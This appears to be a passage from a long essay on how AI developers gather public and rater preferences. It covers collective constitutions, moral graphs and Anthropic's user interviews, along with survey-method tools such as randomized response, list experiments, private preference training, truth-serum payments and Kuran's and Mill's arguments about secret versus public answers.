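score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.76 and the statement qualifies. If 99% and 60% agree, the score is 0.59 and the statement does not qualify, even if the first group is twice as large and overall agreement is 86%.

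*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this procedure is still a form of majority rule. That is only partly right, since the larger group can't push a statement through alone. But a minority too small or scattered for the software to recognise as a group doesn't get this protection.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at maths and language. Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

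Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" were 75 percentage points apart, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of low polarisation. The gap may also reflect how easy the statements were to accept. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, among the known limitations of surveys. Few people would vote against honesty or kindness, and votes for both don't show what a chatbot should do when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

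### From conversations to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise the vagueness of the public statements, such as that the AI should be fun or that it should always do the right thing. They propose moral graph elicitation instead, in which people say what matters to them in a particular case.

They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person picked one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

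GPT-4 then asked what a chatbot should consider when replying. If the person answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, or what the person had paid attention to when making a similar choice. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. One person's card might list ways to help the girl make her own decision, and another's might list older people in her life who could advise her. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

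GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit when people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's credit passes to D even though nobody compared D with B. This is meant to let relevant experience count for more than it would in a simple vote. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the abortion decision expressed most often, rose towards the top of the PageRank list as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. This result is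 encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position. However, GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have approved a card too easily, like the people who accepted a chatbot's wrong categories in the experiment by Barari and colleagues. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people and say they don't know by how much.

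They also found that participants were as likely to approve values from other scenarios (38.3%) as from their own (38.2%), and concluded that the values apply widely. But the software had selected cards resembling the participant's own value, and participants would also have produced this result if they approved anything sensible.

### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 people

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about the role they wanted AI to play in their lives. Personal accounts qualified if they were at least two weeks old. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer was a version of Claude, which Anthropic (2025) had first tested on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms.

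One participant posted a transcript online under the title *what the ai*. The interviewer started with the last thing the participant had used a chatbot for, then asked:

- what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything
- what larger hope lay behind that wish
- when AI had felt like a step towards it
- how AI might develop in ways that went against it or against their values.

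It added follow-up questions along the way. Claude also coded the answers, giving each person one main hope and any number of concerns. These were the most common:

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
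| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |

Of the people asked, 81% said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they hoped for. Claude rated 67% of the interviews as positive about AI overall. The same person often expressed both hope and fear. For instance, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it.

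The figures depend on how Claude coded the interviews. The share of interviewees who raised unreliability is 27% when Claude codes only the answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it counts any substantial mention in the interview. Claude might also interpret vague remarks about AI too favorably, which human coders could check by reading a random sample. O'Connor worries more generally about what is lost when researchers neither conduct the interviews nor read what people said.

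Anthropic warns that the participants were active users who had found AI worth using. The interview also asked about hopes before concerns, so people may have focused on the positive and put less effort into later answers. In its report on the earlier test, Anthropic also noted that people knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed their answers.

### The sponsor and its product

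The posted transcript opens with the interviewer introducing itself as an AI from Anthropic. This could affect people's answers because they know which company wants the information and are talking to the kind of product they are being asked to judge.

According to the social reference theory, knowing the sponsor matters if people believe the sponsor can learn their answers and might react badly. Anthropic says on its privacy page that it stores the December interviews for up to five years and removes user IDs before its researchers read them directly. Its safety team may review interviews that appear to break the usage rules. A user who fears the company has some reason to be careful, but admitting to wanting more free time carries little risk.

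The direction of any bias is also unclear. Some users may be kind to a company they like, while others may exaggerate their complaints because the interviewer told them their answers would help shape Claude. About 12% of participants were concerned that AI is too restricted, and they had an obvious reason to emphasize that concern.

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI learned that the organisers were AI researchers who wanted their AI to reflect the public's values. That may have encouraged participants to sound public-spirited.

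The interviewer's identity might matter more for opinions about AI than for other topics, much as white residents of Detroit gave different answers about race to Black and white interviewers. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem because its AI interviewer asked 571 people about migration rather than AI. But the evidence that people are polite to computers is weak, and the participant who posted the transcript freely criticised AI art and flattering chatbots.

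People who dislike AI may say less to it. O'Connor describes trials by Nesta, a British innovation agency, in which people who were suspicious of AI tended to give short answers. Their opinions would then take up less of the transcripts, even if they answered honestly.

An experiment could separate sponsor effects from mode effects by randomly varying whether people think Anthropic or a university is asking, and whether they talk to Claude or fill in a plain form. Comparing answers between sponsors within the same format would measure the sponsor effect, and comparing formats under the same sponsor would measure the mode effect. A third group with a human interviewer would be needed to show whether a mode effect came from talking to an AI in particular.

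### People who never take part

Changing the sponsor or using a plain form would still leave out people who don't use Claude. In late 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, including people who don't use AI (Anthropic, 2026). Overall, 64% worried about job losses from AI, compared with 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of people who didn't use it at all.

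A survey that reached only the daily users would report 54%, 10 points too low for the public as a whole, even if every one of them answered honestly. A random sample of 80,508 would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, but that calculation doesn't apply to a sample of people who chose to take part. Weighting the sample by age or country helps only if users and non-users of the same age and country think alike.

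Distrust probably keeps some people away too. Only 15% of Americans in the YouGov survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and people who distrust a company seem less likely to accept an invitation from its chatbot. Collective Constitutional AI excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, although AI may affect them as well.

Anthropic's two projects can't measure the size of this bias directly. Only 22% of the Claude users raised jobs and the economy, but they had to think of the concern themselves, whereas YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms.

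### Cars for other people to buy

Even an honest answer from a representative sample may not match what people choose for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which appeared in *Science* in 2016, asked Americans about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. They ran six online surveys, with these main results:

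| Question | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 451 | 23% approved |
| How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member is riding with you? | 259 | Median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
| Should the law require the sacrifice, if it saves ten people? | 376 | Average agreement of about 40 out of 100 |
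| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government requires such sacrifices? | 393 | Median of 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the rule |

In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

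Dishonesty is not a good explanation for this gap, because people gave both the noble answer and the selfish one in the same survey. Someone who wanted to impress the researchers could also have claimed that they would buy the self-sacrificing car.

In a crash that will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, a person who doesn't know which of the 11 they will be has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car minimises deaths, and a 10 in 11 chance if it protects the passenger. But a buyer expects to be the passenger. A person can therefore consistently want everyone to have cars that minimise deaths and still prefer to own one that protects its passenger, which Bonnefon and colleagues call a social dilemma.

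Family loyalty may also contribute. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that when people in the original data imagined riding alone, they slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths. Some may think it noble to risk their own life but wrong to risk their child's.

The purchase answers in these surveys are only stated intentions about a product that hardly existed in 2015. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people steer a virtual car into one of two lanes with different obstacles, and they generally spared the greater number. One condition involved sacrificing themselves. This suggests that people would act on their stated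 approval of saving more lives, but it doesn't replicate the finding about purchases, and no one's life was at risk.

A similar gap could arise with chatbots. About 11% of the people Anthropic interviewed worried that AI is too agreeable, but some of them may still click thumbs-up when it agrees with them. Both responses can be sincere, as with the rater who laughs at a cruel joke but doesn't want a chatbot to tell it.

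### What people may hide about their own use of AI

Questions about AI are most likely to be sensitive when they concern a person's own behaviour. People may feel lazy admitting that they rely heavily on a chatbot, or seem lonely if they admit to having an AI companion. Employees could lose their jobs for using AI at work without declaring it.

In Anthropic's test with professionals, 69% of the general workforce sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told Claude about a process they had kept from everyone at work. An AI interviewer may therefore be a good choice for asking about AI use that people hide from colleagues, even if it is a poor choice for asking their opinions about AI.

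Anthropic's percentages imply that about 550 of the 80,508 people in the December interviews asked for a romantic relationship with AI. The true number may well be higher, because the study allowed each person only one main hope and the interviewer asked people not to share private information. That request protects participants, but it probably discourages some of the admissions researchers would want to count.

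There is some evidence that people misreport how they use AI, but it is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's test, 65% of professionals described their use of AI as mainly collaborative, while only 47% of tasks in Claude's usage records fit that description. People may be more willing to say that they work with AI than that it does their work for them. However, the figures come from different groups, and one counts people while the other counts tasks. A person who collaborates on most tasks but automates a few very frequent ones could answer honestly and still add to the gap.

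*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring underreporting. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, which gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

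The researchers also examined the chat histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share them. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the survey respondents were also weekly users. If the same share of them had used AI on a study, at least 43% of all respondents should have said yes, nearly four times as many as did.

That looks like heavy underreporting, but some of the gap probably has other causes. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of them, so many people could have forgotten a single use. A language model also classified which studies involved AI help. If it wrongly flagged 1 study in 2,000, a worker who had completed 1,000 studies without help would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

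Even rare AI assistance matters when developers ask the public what it values, because the answers will sometimes be a chatbot's opinions. Of the assisted studies, 55% contained AI-written material in personal answers, such as attitudes or preferences. In Nesta's early trials, some people also asked ChatGPT for the "right" answers to an AI interviewer's questions.

A badly designed question can hide misconduct even when people are willing to admit it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a survey that asked teams in a software organisation about the policy on AI. Employees could answer that they knew the policy and followed it, but not that they knew it and ignored it.

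## Indirect questions, added noise and payments for truthful answers

Self-administration hides an answer from the interviewer, but the organisation running the survey still receives it. The list experiment that Sehgal and colleagues ran on Prolific hides the answer from the organisation too, because nobody can tell from one worker's count whether that worker used AI. Survey researchers have other methods that hide the answer from everyone, and some that try to make lying look risky or expensive.

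### Warner's spinner

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed using chance to hide what each answer means. To find out how many people used marijuana in the past year, an interviewer would give each respondent a spinner and look away. With probability p the spinner points to "I used marijuana", and otherwise to "I did not use marijuana". The respondent says only whether the statement is true of them. The interviewer hears the answer but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

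Two groups say yes: users whose spinner pointed to the first statement, and non-users whose spinner pointed to the second. If π is the true share of users (the π* of the earlier formula for sensitivity bias), the share of yes answers is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = π(2p − 1) + (1 − p)

Solving for π, and using the observed share λ̂ in place of λ, gives Warner's estimate:

π̂ = (λ̂ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

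If p is 0.75 and 35% of people say yes, the estimate is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 20%. A yes from one person raises the chance that they are a user from 20% to only 43%. With p = 1 the method becomes a direct question, and with p = 0.5 the answers contain no information.

This privacy makes the estimate noisier. Its variance with n respondents is

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

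The first term is the usual sampling error and the second comes from the spinner. With p = 0.75, 1,000 respondents and a true prevalence of 20%, the terms are 0.00016 and 0.00075, so the standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question. The spinner is worth using only if the direct question has a bias of more than about 2.7 points (the square root of 0.00075), as it would if more than roughly one user in seven denied being one. With 10,000 respondents, the threshold falls to 0.9 points because the spinner adds less noise.

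These calculations assume that people follow the spinner honestly. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004) found six studies in which this could be checked, because the researchers already knew that every respondent had the sensitive characteristic. The correct estimate was therefore 100%. Five of the studies also questioned people face to face, and randomized response did better in three of them and worse in two. In Locander and colleagues' study, the estimate was 20 points too low with randomized response and 32 points too low face to face. In Kulka and colleagues' study, it was 28 points too low with randomized response and 16 points too low face to face.

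The study by van der Heijden and colleagues had the largest shortfalls. Face-to-face interviews missed 75% of cases and a computer-assisted interview missed 81%, while two versions of randomized response missed 51% and 54%. That is a real improvement, but about half of the people still weren't telling the truth or following the instructions. Across all six studies, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found an average shortfall of 38 points for randomized response and 42 for face-to-face interviews, a small gain for such a cumbersome procedure.

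Some respondents may distrust the spinner and say no whatever it shows. If 10% did this in the marijuana example, the estimate would fall from 20% to 13%. Others may misunderstand the instructions and answer at random. This raises the estimate when the behavior is rare, because the formula counts each of them as half a user. If 2% of people use heroin and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%.

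The six validation studies couldn't detect the second problem, because everyone in them had the characteristic. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also pooled 32 studies that compared randomized response with other methods but had no outside check. Randomized response was rated better on 168 of 226 questions, usually because it gave a higher figure, but confused respondents can also raise the figure.

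*Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) still found surprisingly few applications of the technique half a century after Warner proposed it.

### Flipping preference labels

Warner mentioned a second version of the method, in which the spinner tells respondents whether to state their group truthfully or falsely. He thought it would feel quite different to respondents, but the statistics are identical. For a preference label, this version keeps the rater's choice with probability p and reverses it otherwise.

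Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use this device to give raters differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's data from the output. The limit is a number, ε. Whatever the output is, it can be at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other. A recorded "A" has probability p if the rater chose A and 1 − p if the rater chose B, so

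e^ε = p / (1 − p), or ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.75, the ratio is 3 and ε is about 1.1, so an observer's odds about what the rater chose can change by at most a factor of three. In the marijuana example, a yes moved the odds of being a user from 1:4 to 3:4, which is equivalent to the 43% probability above.

Training on flipped labels as if they were real would make the reward model too unsure of every comparison. Because the developer knows p, it can correct for this. Let L(A) be the ordinary training loss when the recorded choice is A, which is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to A. The corrected loss for a recorded A is

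[p × L(A) − (1 − p) × L(B)] / (2p − 1)

Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance, so that L(A) is 0.31 and L(B) is 1.31. With p = 0.75, the corrected loss is −0.19 if the recorded label is A and 1.81 if it is B. If the rater really chose A, the recorded label is A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the loss from an honest label. Chowdhury and colleagues leave out the division by 2p − 1, which changes the scale of the loss but not which reward model minimises it.

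The correction removes the bias from flipping but not the noise. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the reward model's error grows by a factor of 1/(2p − 1). When p is 0.75, the factor is 2, so a developer would need about four times as many labels for the same accuracy. Warner had calculated the same fourfold increase for surveys, from 100 respondents to about 400, if half the population belongs to each group. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

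Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, tested something very similar on real preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their method randomly rescales the loss for each example instead of flipping its label, but the algebra comes to the same thing as flipping labels and applying the corrected loss. They compared it with uncorrected flipping on an Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 comparisons. With ε = 1, which corresponds to reversing 27% of the labels, the trained models favoured the reply that people had chosen in these shares of test pairs:

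| Model | Flipped labels, no correction | Private training without bias | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Repeated runs differed by about one point, so the advantage for Pythia could be chance, but the advantages for the other two models are probably real. The correction reversed most of the drop in performance that flipping had caused in those two models. Only the uncorrected version of randomized response lost the comparison, though Jiang and colleagues present the results as a defeat for the method as a whole.

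DP-SGD, a more common form of private training, adds noise to every parameter update. It protects the text as well as the label, but it produced almost no learning here. Even at the much weaker privacy level of ε = 16, the Qwen model favoured the chosen reply only 55% of the time.

The value of ε matters when interpreting such results. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and gender. Randomized response did about as well as training without privacy protection, but its best result came at ε = 16. By ε = 9, as they point out, the method changes fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels on average, so it protects hardly anybody. On a second set of opinion questions, training without privacy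 protection raised a measure of similarity to people's real answers from 0.69 to 0.84, while randomized response with ε = 1 reached only 0.75.

In all of these experiments, software added the noise after people had answered. The raters and survey respondents didn't know about it, so it can't have made them more honest. Warner's method was supposed to work because respondents knew in advance that their answers would reveal little. To get that benefit, a developer would have to flip labels on the rater's own device before receiving them, and persuade raters that this happens. Raters would have to trust the software, whereas a respondent using Warner's method can watch a spinner turn. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling raters about such flipping changes their choices.

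Raters also give far more answers than survey respondents do. A threefold limit on one label gives little protection to someone who labels hundreds of similar pairs, because the random flips average out and the rater's preferences become clear. Protecting the rater requires dividing the privacy budget among all of their labels. If 100 labels share an ε of 1.1, the software can keep each true choice with a probability of only 50.3%. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under this rater-level protection, the error of randomized response grows with the number of labels per rater.

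Flipping would also interfere with quality checks. With p = 0.75, two raters who both prefer A produce matching labels only 62.5% of the time, and a rater who clicks at random matches anyone 50% of the time. An auditor would find it harder to catch careless raters, though the flips would also protect honest raters with unusual tastes.

### Counting statements instead of answering them

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a total. Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. Interviewers read a control group four statements about the campaign, such as "You met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy." People said how many were true of them but not which. A second group heard the same list plus "You received money from a party or politician." A third heard the same list plus a statement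 that they had voted for someone because of such money.

The control group's average was 1.73 statements and the second group's was 1.93. The extra statement must account for the difference, so about 20% had received money. The third group's average was 1.96, which implies that 23% had let money influence their vote. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is just noise that more people appear to have been influenced by money than received it. When asked directly, a similar share of people said they had received money, but clearly fewer said it had influenced their vote.

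List experiments are noisy because only some respondents see the sensitive statement, and the other statements add variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that in a typical design the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, it gives a better estimate of prevalence only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.5 percentage points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 list experiments in their meta-analysis were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

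The meta-analysis covered work up to the end of 2017 and estimated bias by subtracting each list estimate from the direct one. A positive figure means people overreport when asked directly.

| Topic | Experiments | Average bias, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
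| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |

Most of these averages are below 10 points, and the largest is for questions about governments that can imprison people for the wrong answer. The near-zero results for prejudice surprised the researchers. Perhaps people hold the views they report, or perhaps the list doesn't reassure them. A person who says that all five statements are true has admitted to the sensitive one, and a list can't reveal what people hide from themselves. Even the pooled results can't rule out a bias of several points, but they are consistent with the findings of Stark and colleagues, who found only weak evidence that white Americans tell a computer things about race that they won't tell an interviewer.

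A list experiment can't produce preference labels, because it never reveals which reply a particular rater prefers. But it could measure how much raters misreport as a group. In the invented example of the funeral joke, 62% of raters publicly chose the tame reply but only 38% privately preferred it. A developer could give half of 1,000 raters a list that included "I found the crude reply funnier", and compare the result with the raters' direct choices. With 1,000 people, the method can reliably detect a bias of 16 points or more, so it would probably detect this 24-point gap. The developer could also use the two shares to calculate the bonus b needed to correct the reward. But normally only a few raters see each pair, so a developer could afford to do this for a handful of test cases at most. The closest anyone has come seems to be the Prolific experiment on AI use, which asked about workers'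 conduct, not their preferences.

### Telling people that a lie will show

Unlike methods that protect privacy, the bogus pipeline convinces people that a machine or laboratory test will reveal the truth, so that lying would only add to the embarrassment. The psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the original version in 1971. They attached participants to an impressive device and falsely claimed that it could measure their real attitudes. Later researchers collected breath or saliva from smokers and said they would test it. Krumpal cites two meta-analyses of the method, one on smoking and one on alcohol and marijuana, all subjects for which a chemical test is believable.

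People often admit to more under these conditions, but the method depends on deception. Participants can't properly consent to a test when the researchers lie about it, and they may feel cheated when they find out. Someone who learns that a research team faked a lie detector also has less reason to believe the next team's promise of confidentiality. Researchers can avoid the deception by actually running the test, as in the studies that checked students' urine for nicotine.

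A developer who tried this on raters, by claiming to have software that detects insincere choices, would deceive its own workers, and those who believed the claim would probably try to guess which choices the software would classify as sincere. The honest equivalent is to include some pairs with a known right answer and tell raters about them. That can discourage careless work on questions of fact, but it doesn't help with questions of taste.

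### Paying for answers that predict other people's

A bonus for agreeing with another rater tempts raters to lie, just as an auditor's agreement check does. Suppose a second rater prefers joke A 80% of the time when the first rater prefers A, and 65% of the time when the first rater prefers joke B. A first rater who prefers B has a better chance of the bonus if she says A, 65% instead of 35%.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, changes the bonus to remove this temptation. It treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays by the accuracy of the forecast. Saying A counts as forecasting an 80% chance that the other rater says A, and saying B counts as forecasting 65%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the other rater actually said. For the rater who likes B, the expected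 scores are

- if she says B: 0.65 × ln 0.65 + 0.35 × ln 0.35 = −0.65
- if she says A: 0.65 × ln 0.80 + 0.35 × ln 0.20 = −0.71.

The rater now earns slightly more by answering honestly, even though most people disagree with her. But the developer must know the 80% and 65% figures in advance, and the rater must believe that the other rater is being honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns

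ln(actual share who gave it / typical predicted share)

where the typical prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. The rater also loses points for an inaccurate prediction.

The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own taste as evidence about others'. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, and that everyone is honest:

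| | Raters who prefer A | Raters who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share they expect to choose B | 20% | 35% |
| Score for their answer | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Score for their prediction | −0.10 | −0.01 |

B earns more because it is more popular than the typical prediction of 25%. The raters who prefer A couldn't have known that answering B would pay more. They expected 20% of people to choose B, and if they had been right, A would have scored about 0.04 and B about −0.11. Both groups expect to do best by telling the truth.

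The proof assumes many raters who start from the same beliefs about what people in general like and differ only in their own tastes. It also assumes that they care only about the score and expect everyone else to be honest. Real raters may meet none of these conditions. If they all agree to pick the longer reply, for example, no one gains by being the only honest one. The rewards for honesty are also small. In the peer-prediction example, the rater gains 0.06 points by telling the truth, which at ten cents a point is less than a penny. A rater who thinks an auditor will see that she laughed at a joke about funerals may willingly give up that money to hide it.

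Researchers have tried such payments on paid online workers, though mostly for tasks with right answers. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found that workers analysed the content of web pages more accurately when they had a financial reason to think about how others would answer. The improvement probably reflects effort more than candour. Whether these payments would make people more honest about which chatbot reply they prefer is still mostly a theoretical question.

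### Rules that make exaggeration useless

A developer can also keep the payments the same and change how it combines the answers. Using the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a rater whose score is already below the median can't change the median by lowering that score further.

The median gets this protection by ignoring how strongly people feel. Suppose five raters score two replies from 0 to 10:

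| | Three raters | Two raters | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Reply B | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 5 |

A developer who uses the median would choose A, which three people like slightly more than B and two people can't stand. Using the average would lead the developer to choose B, which nobody dislikes much, but it would also give the three people a reason to exaggerate how much they prefer A.

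Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the worst case, any strategyproof method for RLHF produces a policy k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which estimates a separate reward function for each rater and takes a cautious median of them. With enough raters and enough labels, and if the labels cover the relevant kinds of reply, the resulting policy approaches the best one. The theorems assume idealised raters, and each rater has to label enough pairs for the developer to estimate that person's preferences separately.

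None of these rules helps when raters all misreport in the same direction. If everyone adds a point to the respectable joke, the median rises by a point. The corrected loss has the same limitation, because it reverses the flips that the software made but not the rater's own misreporting.

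## Whether private answers are the right ones to train on

Spinners, statement lists and payments for truthful answers help researchers find out what people would say if nobody could hold it against them. In a survey of drug use, these private answers are better only because they are more likely to match the facts. A question about how a chatbot should behave may have no factually correct answer, so a developer who gets one answer in private and another in public still has to decide which to use.

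Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague who stammers. Reply A is gentle, and reply B cruelly mocks the stammer. A rater laughs at B and chooses it when nobody can see her choice, but chooses A when an auditor can see it.

### When pressure hides what people think

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. Someone who conveys a different preference in public is engaging in what he calls preference falsification. In his model, a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that maximises

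V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputation the person gains by supporting y. This gain grows with the number of people who already support y. N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself, which is greatest when y equals x. The formula leaves out the political outcome because one person among millions can hardly affect it. People with stronger preferences hold out longer against pressure.

A small example shows how this can produce a false consensus. Ten people privately dislike their government, but only one opposes it openly whatever the others do. The second and third will join once 20% of the group openly opposes the government, the fourth at 30%, the fifth at 40%, and so on up to the tenth at 90%. Open opposition stays at 10%, and the government looks safe. If the second person becomes slightly braver and joins at 10%, opposition rises to 20%, which brings in the third person, then the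 fourth, until all ten openly oppose the government, even though nobody's private opinion of it has changed.

Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that the country was stable and his position secure. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

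A developer who sees 90% of raters choose the gentle joke could be similarly mistaken about how much they agree. Raters seldom see one another's choices, so a sudden cascade is unlikely. But where a company checks raters' answers against the majority's, each mild dissenter who gives in makes the majority larger and makes dissent riskier for the rest.

According to an explainer in The Hindu, preference falsification is common among people with minority beliefs. A rater who stammers might enjoy jokes about stammering that an auditor would find cruel, but not admit it. His visible labels would then reflect what other people think someone like him should find offensive.

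However, social influence shapes private opinions too. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's ideas, explains that private opinion eventually moves against thoughts that are unwelcome in public, partly because people who never hear an idea may never think of it. Public pressure can also favour unkindness. A rater whose colleagues enjoy mockery might choose B in public but dislike it in private.

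### Mill's case against the secret ballot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that people should normally vote in public. A vote gives the voter power over others, so he considered it a trust, like a juror's verdict, not something to use for one's own pleasure. He thought many voters had "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and would want to admit only to the second. In secret they would more readily vote out of greed, malice or rivalry. He also thought secrecy would give voters the wrong idea of their task, since a man who need not tell anyone how he voted would probably assume he may vote as he likes.

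A rater also has a little power over other people, including those the model will joke about. Mill's argument suggests that these people have a legitimate interest in how she uses that power. He similarly thought that a man's wife and daughters were entitled to know whether he would vote for a candidate who supported married women's right to own property.

Mill accepted secret voting in some cases. A member of a private club who votes on a new member decides only whom he wants to associate with, so he may vote as he likes, and secrecy avoids a quarrel. Mill also thought secrecy was the smaller evil when powerful people can punish voters. He believed that landlords, employers and customers had been able to do this in England thirty years earlier, but that voters' own selfishness had since become the greater danger.

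Mill's exception for coercion applies well to many raters, because an auditor who dislikes their choices can cause them to lose work. His argument therefore supports showing labels to the people they affect more than it supports showing them to an employer.

Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, goes further and rejects the assumption that secrecy is justified only on prudential grounds, such as preventing coercion. She considers privacy central to democratic citizenship. If she is right, raters might deserve some privacy even when nobody can punish them for their answers.

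Mill's case also depends on who is watching. The Detroit experiment on race suggests that people may give different public answers to different audiences. Mill anticipated the objection that the audience might have poor judgment. He replied that being answerable helps even then, because it makes a person decide in advance "what he shall say if called to account for his actions". Psychologists have tested something close to this claim.

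### Thinking harder or just agreeing

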